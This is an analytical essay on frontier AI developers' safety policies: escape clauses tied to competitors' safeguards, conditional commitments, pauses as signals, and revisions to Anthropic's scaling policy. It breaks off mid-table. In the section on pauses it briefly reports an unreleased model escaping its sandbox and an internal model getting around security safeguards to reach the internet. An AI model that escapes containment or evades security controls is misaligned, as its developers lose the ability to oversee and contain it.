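The duty not to endanger others explains why a developer should not lower its safeguards. It does less to explain why a developer should lead, for example by adopting an expensive safeguard before anyone else has it. In *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, Maltais defends this kind of leadership in climate policy, arguing that rich states should cut their emissions far ahead of others, even if they expect little in return for years, and that this demand is fair.

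He begins by explaining why countries protected the ozone layer but have done badly on climate change. He compares the two problems on five features, which can also be used to assess frontier AI.

| Feature | Ozone, according to Maltais | Climate, according to Maltais | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few | Many countries, nearly all industries | A few companies, for now |
| Do those who pay for protection also suffer the damage? | Mostly | Often not | Partly, since a catastrophe could reach anyone |
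| When protection pays off | Fairly soon | Much later | Possibly soon |
| Certainty that it will pay off | Very high | Much lower | Low, since nobody sees a catastrophe that was prevented |
| Difficulty and cost of the solution | Low | Far higher | Low for some safeguards, very high for others |

Maltais thinks governments can't quickly change most of these features, but that powerful states can change the last one. If they develop low-carbon technology and show that a country can prosper with it, they reduce the cost and uncertainty for everyone else. An international agreement then becomes politically possible.

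Going first is expensive, though. Maltais cites a model that compares immediate global cooperation with a scenario where the mostly rich OECD countries start alone in 2012, joined by Brazil, Russia, India and China in 2031 and the rest of the world in 2051. When they go first, the OECD countries pay about $200 billion in 2016, compared with $100 billion under full cooperation, and just under $800 billion in 2051, compared with $500 billion. They also have no guarantee that the others will ever follow.

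Maltais distinguishes two burdens, each with its own fair shares. One is the work that an effective climate agreement would divide up, and the other is the work of making such an agreement possible, which he calls a start-up cost. He compares this to taxation. We can ask what each person should pay, and whether honest taxpayers should cover for evaders, but someone first has to create a tax system. On this view, a state that leads is doing its share of the start-up work in addition to its share of the later scheme, rather than doing more than its fair share because others do less.

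Maltais rejects the objection that cooperation is difficult only because some states choose not to cooperate, so the fault and the burden should be theirs alone. He replies that the same reasoning would rule out burdens we already expect people to bear. If everyone behaved well, people could have collective security or public health without political institutions. We still expect well-behaved people to accept and support those institutions, though they bear this burden only because others would not cooperate otherwise. Rejecting every burden of this kind comes close to anarchism. Maltais admits that he hasn't refuted anarchism, but that result is incompatible with most theories of justice.

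To decide who should lead, he uses criteria from the political philosopher David Miller, which include being responsible for a problem, benefiting from it and being able to act. Highly developed states come first on every relevant criterion. The leading AI developers would too, because they build the risky models, earn the revenue and employ many of the people who know how to build safeguards.

A developer that builds a working safeguard and publishes the method makes it easier for others to copy and harder for them to claim that it can't be done. Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is a first-hand account from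 someone with a stake in the strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. GovAI reports that Anthropic has also committed to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and it could match them at a similar cost.

AI differs from the climate case in two important ways. First, a rich state that cuts its emissions stays rich, but a developer that falls behind may lose the position that made it worth copying. Second, a leading AI company influences more than its competitors' safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence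 on others' safety but also speeds up the field.

Maltais claims only that capable states should pay their fair share of the start-up cost, not that they must continue alone until everyone has joined. He leaves open whether leaders should cover for other capable states that refuse to lead. By his argument, a developer that had spent years demonstrating a safeguard nobody copied could reasonably say it had done its share. Any remaining obligation to use the safeguard would come from its duty not to endanger people.

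### A pause as a signal

A company can also go first by being the first to stop. Halting a profitable project because the company considers it dangerous gives outsiders evidence that a written warning does not, because halting the project costs the company much more than writing a warning.

A pause can be stronger evidence of danger than a warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has strong evidence of serious danger. A developer with such evidence would publish a warning 90% of the time. One without it might still do so 60% of the time, out of general caution or to make its technology sound impressive. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise the government's estimate only from 20% to about 27%. If a developer with the evidence would pause 50% of the time and one without it only 2% of the time, a pause should raise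 the estimate from 20% to about 86%.

GovAI applies this reasoning to Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider coordination problem. GovAI does not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would pause before others do, but if China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

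Anthropic has predicted that a pause by one company would fail as a signal. In a 2026 report, which the Russian news site Rambler quotes in *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*, the company wrote that it could stop alone at any time but that this would achieve almost nothing. Another company would take the lead, and there would still be no broad public debate. Officials might also decide that the company was alarmist, and its competitors might use the pause to attract its staff and investors.

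No leading developer has yet paused training for long enough to show how governments would react to a pause that clearly hurt it, so recent delays are only a weak test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic delayed its own training in November. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. The US government did not respond by requiring a slowdown, and President Trump had rejected calls for one in September for fear of losing ground to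 China. But these delays were short, and Anthropic's was only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued.

Developers often say they can't do more because the political will for strict regulation is lacking. Critics reply that developers help create political will, since legislators rely on them to learn what is dangerous and what is feasible. When the head of a leading company calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Amodei did in November, he makes it a little less feasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say separately whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. GovAI made a related criticism in its analysis of the February rewrite, arguing that if no company can act alone, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

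Amodei has since moved in that direction. His November essay proposes federal legislation with mandatory testing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and other constraints on the pace of development. This answers much of GovAI's criticism but not Mowshowitz's, because a legislator who reads the essay still can't tell whether Amodei would welcome a complete stop that included China.

### If careful developers stop

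The main objection to keeping the standard, which Anthropic gave for its February rewrite, is that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. Within months, competitors would have the most capable models. The careful developer could no longer do safety research on those models and would have less influence on other companies and governments. It would have reduced the risk from its own models, but the world might be more dangerous.

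A developer that keeps a standard its competitors ignore may fall behind them. This is a serious objection, but it applies much more strongly to standards that require stopping than to standards that require safeguards. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and both would otherwise advance at the same speed. If a safeguard slows it by 5%, it loses about 18 days of progress a year and stays ahead for about five years. If it pauses for six months, it is three months behind when it resumes. A developer can therefore keep a safeguard that slows it this little and still stay at the frontier.

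Anthropic makes this objection but does not treat it as a reason to remove the safeguards it already has. According to GovAI, the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause commitment but kept the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and security measures. Anthropic promised to maintain at least that level of protection whatever its competitors do.

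The line between the two kinds of standard is not perfectly sharp. Ten safeguards that each slowed development by 5% would use up a three-month lead in six months if the delays added up. Some safeguards also do not exist yet, and a rule that forbids training a model without a safeguard nobody can build is in effect a pause commitment. According to GovAI, Level 4 on the security scale from RAND, an American research institute, would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now lists Level 4 only as a recommendation for the industry, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, claims that Level 5 isn't currently possible.

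Where the standard does require stopping, one reply from its defenders is that the objection is a prediction by an interested party. Anthropic earns money from continuing, and its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same prediction, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause and the prediction will seem to come true. The prediction could still be true, however, and GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's justification and considers the collective action problem real. The sensible response is to ask for evidence about particular competitors, such as how far behind they are and which safeguards they lack.

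The objection that a company that pauses alone will lose its lead seems weak against the short delays companies have tried, but strong against a long pause. Anthropic delayed its own next model within a few months of OpenAI's pause rather than racing ahead. Given Amodei's estimate of how far Chinese models trail, a six-week delay is far too short to give them the lead, though a pause of several years could. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an international agreement likely to be necessary.

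A company that removes its safeguards to keep up with competitors is no longer a careful developer, because good intentions alone protect nobody. The objection can justify giving up some protection to stay at the frontier, but not so much that the company's presence there no longer makes anyone safer.

A company that falls behind still has some influence. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A company that pauses training can also still study the models it has. These advantages shrink as a pause continues, because a safety method that works on last year's model may fail on a competitor's new one.

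Some defenders of the standard would keep it even if the prediction were correct. They argue that if a careless company overtakes a careful one and causes a disaster, the careless company is responsible, just as a drunk driver is responsible for his crash. This argument is convincing when the careful company would otherwise have to endanger people itself for a small or doubtful benefit. It is much less convincing if stopping would make a catastrophe far more likely, because the careful company's innocence would not help the victims.

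Leading developers have accepted that competition cannot justify everything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei, who believes AI can be built safely, goes further and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Less careful developers could set the pace after that stop too, so he does not regard that objection as decisive in every case. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise when to stop and then do it. A published account of what evidence would change Amodei's mind would make the promise easier to believe.

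## The case for relaxing safeguards to match a less careful competitor

A developer can accept that it must not endanger the public and still think it may sometimes remove a safeguard. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model that will help anyone build a weapon. A terrorist blocked by the careful developer's filter can now use the competitor's model, so the filter may no longer prevent much harm. If it prevents none, removing it puts nobody in greater danger, and the developer can spend the money it saves on something more useful.

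Developers took up this reasoning quickly. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's first framework in 2023 and Google DeepMind's in 2024 did not compare the risks of the company's own models with those of competitors' models. By October 2025, at least six companies made this comparison in their frameworks, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

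### The cost of a safeguard that no longer helps

Safeguards are expensive whether or not they prevent harm. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely by task. The company also reported that stricter security had caused great cost and delay to its research.

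Safeguards can also burden users. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. If criminals had a comparable model without restrictions, limits like these could do real damage, for example by leaving a hospital's security team waiting for access while the criminals searched the hospital's software for flaws.

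A safeguard can stop being worth the burden it puts on users when a competitor releases a comparable model without it. Suppose a filter stops 100 would-be attackers a year and wrongly delays 10,000 legitimate users, or 100 users for each attacker. If 95 of those attackers switch to a competitor's unfiltered model, the filter stops only five but still delays 10,000 users, or 2,000 for each attacker. It is still well worth having if each of the five could start an epidemic, but probably not if they could only deface websites.

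A developer may recover some of the cost of a safeguard. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for future regulation. These benefits could continue even if the safeguard no longer reduced total risk.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether a safeguard still prevents harm depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Williams and colleagues think developers are generally right to measure it. Catastrophes are so rare that absolute risk is hard to estimate, but a developer can often test whether its model helps an attacker more than the alternatives do. The result depends heavily on which alternative the developer chooses for the comparison.

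Suppose a group of amateurs is trying to build a biological weapon and always uses the most helpful tool it can get. With the developer's new model and no safeguards, the group's chance of success is 10%. The table compares that chance with four baselines, again using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Group's chance of success in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 9 percentage points |
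| The tools available at a past date | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| The developer's own previous model | 5% | 5 percentage points |
| A competitor's current, unprotected model | 9% | 1 percentage point |

The absolute risk is the same in every row. If the developer ignored any increase below 2 percentage points, it would need safeguards under the first three baselines but not when it compared itself with the competitor.

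All four baselines are in use. Excerpts collected by METR show that Google DeepMind measured one biological threshold against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI compares a novice's abilities with what 2021 tools allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an earlier one. The newest and most disputed baseline is competitors' models.

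The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has described the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines. A baseline fixed at a particular date gives developers a clear and consistent standard. But a developer that keeps to it could fall behind less careful competitors, and may be unable to keep doing so without industry-wide rules. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

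A baseline that moves with the latest models avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where many small increases add up to a large one. In the example, ten successive models could each add 1.5 percentage points to the group's chance of success, for a total of 15, without any of them needing a safeguard. A single irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for everyone.

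The Forum considers the problem unsolved. As one approach, it suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep a developer from falling below its competitors, but the whole industry could still be too lax.

### OpenAI's conditions

When OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it summarised the escape clause by writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. The full clause in the framework is considerably stricter than the summary.

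Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then relax safeguards only in the same area of capability, so a competitor's careless release of a hacking tool would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI does not explain what counts as rigorous confirmation, and it makes the decision itself.

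OpenAI must also assess that relaxing safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The word "overall" is helpful because it makes the test about danger to the world rather than how OpenAI compares with one careless company. But OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase, and it promises only to "assess" this. The Frontier Model Forum's summary merges the two conditions, so OpenAI seems to need rigorous confirmation that risk will not rise. OpenAI's own text requires such confirmation only of what the competitor has done, which is easier to establish.

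The clause also requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly. This lets outsiders object, and relaxing safeguards secretly under the clause would breach the framework. But OpenAI does not promise advance notice, and attackers might learn from an announcement which models had become easier to misuse.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim. The more careless the competitor is, the less this condition requires. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 10%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 11% and still be more protective. Only its assessment of overall risk could prevent that. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves.

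Competitors' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a launch's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models, judged from public evidence about their safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches.

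In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. It contains no competitor clause, and under it OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the competitor clause in that earlier document still applies. However, using the clause would not release OpenAI from the promises in the newer document, which Californian law requires it to keep. How much protection this adds depends on what level of risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

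### Where other companies make the comparison

Google DeepMind has changed its wording several times. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, but it still argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

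Google DeepMind also changed its test for lowering a model's security. The older wording, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, allowed this if the model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. The September version compared the model with publicly available models that had weaker security, so the test now relied on evidence that other developers protected similar models less, rather than on some evidence that those models were harmless.

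Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced that version in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's higher security standard but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could point to the other's, and neither model would be critical. The same "but-for" reasoning would let all five asbestos mines escape liability. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as significantly updated and more rigorous. The new framework covers loss of control as well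 as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Amazon does not say whether those tools include other companies' AI models.

| Company and version | What it compares its model with | What the comparison affects |
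|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A less protected model from another developer | The safeguards for a model that has reached a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The level of protection against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
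| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

OpenAI's clause has attracted the most criticism, but in one respect it is safer than the wording of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI measures its biological threshold against a 2021 baseline, so a competitor's release does not move the threshold. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to admit that its model was dangerous and explain why it was weakening the safeguards. The other three companies consider what is already available when they decide how dangerous a model is. A competitor's release can therefore keep their model below the threshold, so that their framework never requires safeguards they would later have to relax.

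### What the European code permits

The European Commission's chapter gives developers less room for such comparisons. A company that signs it may proceed with a model only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. This most naturally means that a competitor's carelessness does not make a dangerous model acceptable. A developer might reply that little risk stems from its model if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether European law allows this argument for safety risks.

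The chapter explicitly exempts a developer from the security requirements against theft if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is the best case for relaxing a safeguard. A thief gains little from stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free, and the stronger model's developer can't take it back once people have copies. The exemption is still somewhat crude, because a model that is weaker overall could be better at one dangerous task.

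The chapter also allows a developer to do less testing and reporting if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Another company's model can serve as the reference only if it meets three conditions. A full risk assessment must have found its risks acceptable, unless the model was on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must have enough information to carry out that assessment itself, including access to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

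The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. European developers can therefore save effort by comparing their models with a safe one, whereas an escape clause like OpenAI's lets a developer do less because someone else's model is dangerous.

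### Three judgements a developer has to make

Before relaxing a safeguard because of a competitor, a developer has to judge how capable the competitor's model is, how well the competitor protects it, and how the change would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues show that an error in any of these judgements can lead the developer to remove a safeguard that still works.

A developer may overestimate the competitor's model. Companies find it difficult to assess even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. An outsider has much less information. The competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but a careless company may be the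 least willing to cooperate.

The developer may also underestimate the competitor's safeguards. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and different methods can give equally good protection. Many safeguards are also invisible to someone who only tries out the model. According to *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI's Astra model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky, and some of the company's checks for misuse happen afterwards. A competitor that tested Astra from an ordinary account would see only part of this protection.

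Findings about safeguards also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A competitor that relied on the older result could badly underestimate OpenAI's current safeguards.

The effect on total risk is the hardest to judge. The developer has to predict whether attackers would switch to the competitor's model, and its answer for weapons may not hold for accidents, where each model with weak safeguards can harm its own users. It also has to consider how long the competitor will remain less careful. If the competitor adds a filter a month after the careful developer removes its own, the careful developer's model becomes the more dangerous one.

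Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year. If it still works, removing it adds a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Removing it is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it still works is below 5%. If each of the three judgements is 98% reliable, their errors are independent, and any error means the safeguard still works, that chance is about 6%. The developer should then keep the safeguard, even though it is probably useless. If it cost $200 million a year, the threshold would be 20% and the developer could remove it. The case for relaxing is therefore strongest when a safeguard is very expensive or the harm it prevents is limited, and weakest for the catastrophes that frameworks are mainly about.

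### Why competition biases the errors

A developer can mistakenly remove a safeguard that still works or keep one that no longer does anything. It has more reason to avoid the second mistake, because it pays for the useless safeguard itself, while removing a working one saves it money immediately and puts most of the added risk on other people. A company under pressure is therefore likely to look harder for flaws in the evidence against relaxing safeguards than in the evidence for relaxing them. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that competition could reinforce both tendencies.

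Even without this bias there would be a problem, because a developer needs to find only one careless competitor to justify relaxing its own safeguards. Suppose all five developers now use the safeguard, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given competitor does not. If the errors are independent, each developer has a 34% chance of misjudging at least one of the other four, and there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five developers makes this mistake. In practice they would probably rely on much of the same public evidence, which makes it less likely that any of them makes the mistake but more likely that several make it together.

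Someone without a commercial interest could make the first two judgements more reliably. For example, US officials who examine new models from several companies could compare the capabilities and the safeguards. OpenAI's conditions don't require it to ask them or anyone else outside the company.

### Whether anyone has used such a clause

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard because a competitor's model was less protected. OpenAI recently strengthened its safeguards instead. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it did this work. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had also added monitoring of outside customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

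This is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a careless competitor, because the company did not claim that anyone had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. The lack of announcements is also more informative about OpenAI than about some other companies, because OpenAI has promised to publicly announce any use of its clause. If Microsoft or Amazon rated a model as less dangerous because similar help was already available, the public might never learn that the comparison had affected the rating.

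## The case for commitments that bind only when others are bound

An escape clause starts from a strict rule and lets a developer relax it when a competitor is careless. A developer can instead promise modest protection whatever happens, and stricter protection once there is good evidence that its competitors provide it too. The stricter promise is a conditional commitment.

The main argument for this design is that it lets developers make larger promises. A developer that would never stop for a year on its own might agree to if everyone else did too, because nobody could use the time to overtake it. If everyone's promise takes effect at the same moment, the design also avoids the problem that worried Hobbes, because nobody has to perform first and hope that the others will follow.

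### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic has used both designs. Its first policy, from September 2023, consisted of commitments that pair a capability threshold with required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, has written about these as "if-then commitments". The "if" is about the developer's own model, so the developer's obligations do not depend on anyone else.

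Anthropic's 2023 policy made one exception for the conduct of others. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only if AI was useful in preventing the catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A commercial competitor's weak filters would not have come close to meeting these conditions.

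Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a much broader escape clause. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. In return, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published comparable clauses.

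The trigger's threshold had dropped from an imminent catastrophe to a competitor's missing safeguards, but the default was still strict. Anthropic kept this default in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) reversed the default by separating what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said in its announcement that part of its original strategy had failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that together they would provide the protections no company could provide alone.

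The evidence about the biological risk from Anthropic's models turned out to be ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and its results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

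The old policy had worked better where Anthropic could afford the safeguards. To comply with it, the company developed filters to block weapons requests and began using them in May 2025, at a cost it considers reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic drew on this experience in its 2026 policy, where it promises the affordable safeguards unconditionally but makes its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

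Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 states more clearly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require a pause. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 now bases the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

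Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also redefined the automated research threshold, and the conditional promises to delay apply only to models that cross it. Under version 3.4, AI can make progress much faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal rate but AI tools kept it at normal, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate further.

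### Three scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy lists what the company will do in three situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

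That limit could matter a lot. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, regards three months as the smallest significant lead, and needs nine months of safety work to make its argument. It can stop for five months before its lead falls below three, so the promise would lapse with four months of that work left.

The second scenario, in which competitors have strong safety measures, applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own work until it does.

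In the last scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards at a similar cost. This promise does not require any delay.

The table compares these promises with the policy of October 2024, for a model that has crossed the relevant threshold.

| What Anthropic knows | October 2024 policy | Current policy |
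|---|---|---|
| It is far ahead of everyone | Full safeguards or a pause | A strong safety argument, with delay while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors are safe | Full safeguards or a pause | Protection that matches theirs, with delay if necessary |
| A close competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, with no required delay |
| It cannot tell how safe a close competitor is | Full safeguards or a pause | Anthropic's own plans, with no required delay |

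The two policies differ most in the last row. When Anthropic doesn't know how safe its competitors are, the 2024 policy required strict protection, because Anthropic could do less only if it had evidence that a competitor was careless. The new policy doesn't require it, because Anthropic has to do more only if it has evidence that its competitors are safe. This uncertainty will probably be the usual case, since Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

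The new policy is firmer than the 2024 clause in one respect. The 2024 clause set no limit on how far Anthropic could reduce its safeguards. Under the current policy, a competitor's carelessness doesn't excuse Anthropic from following its own plans, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to an already high risk, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation.

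These conditions matter now that Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. But Amodei estimates that a few months often separate the leading American companies, so it is hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Unless Anthropic has strong evidence that its closest competitors are safe, it is probably in one of the last two rows of the table, where the policy does not require it to delay.

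### The charge of a broken promise

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had promised safeguards at higher capability levels that it had largely not yet defined, and it doubted it could provide them alone. It had three main options. It could keep the promise and pause if it reached a level whose safeguards it could not build. It could define those safeguards so loosely that it could certainly provide them. Or it could openly replace the promise with one it expected to keep.

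Keeping the promise would have best protected Anthropic's credibility, but at the greatest commercial cost, and Anthropic argued that this could leave the least careful developers in front. Defining the promise's terms loosely would have cost the company almost nothing, but it would have been the most misleading option because the promise would have looked the same while requiring much less. Anthropic rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It replaced the promise openly instead, so outsiders could see what they had lost.

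Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He argued that withdrawing a promise does harm even if making it was a mistake, and that this withdrawal would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. In a second post two days later, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

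This second criticism goes slightly too far. Anthropic writes that it "will delay" in two of its scenarios, which is a commitment in the ordinary sense. But its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore withdraw a promise to delay on the same day it became burdensome.

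According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that the company does not treat as binding. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His article *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), published 14 months before the rewrite, also contains a reply to the charge. In it, he argued that developers could not wait for the science of AI risk to mature, because that could take decades. They should instead publish rough commitments early, find their flaws and revise them often, much as a software company does with an early product. On this view, people should have read Anthropic's first policy as a draft.

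Anthropic always described its policy as open to revision. That is a good defense of changing technical details, such as how often to test a model, but a weaker defense of dropping the promise to pause. The promise was valuable because it would hold when it became hard to keep, and expected competition was one of Anthropic's main reasons for dropping it. The policy already had a clause for careless competitors, and Anthropic changed the policy before the situation that clause covered had arisen.

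The reply also creates a problem for the new policy. A conditional commitment can influence competitors only if they believe Anthropic will honour it after they have done their part. If Anthropic's commitments are drafts, a competitor has less reason to spend money on meeting the condition.

### When a promise to match is enough

How much a conditional commitment can achieve depends on what a developer would gain by relaxing its standards while its competitor complies. Suppose two developers each decide whether to follow a strict standard. The table shows how good each outcome is for one developer, in invented units. The competitor has the same payoffs.

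| | Competitor complies | Competitor relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 4 | 0 |
| Developer relaxes | 3 | 2 |

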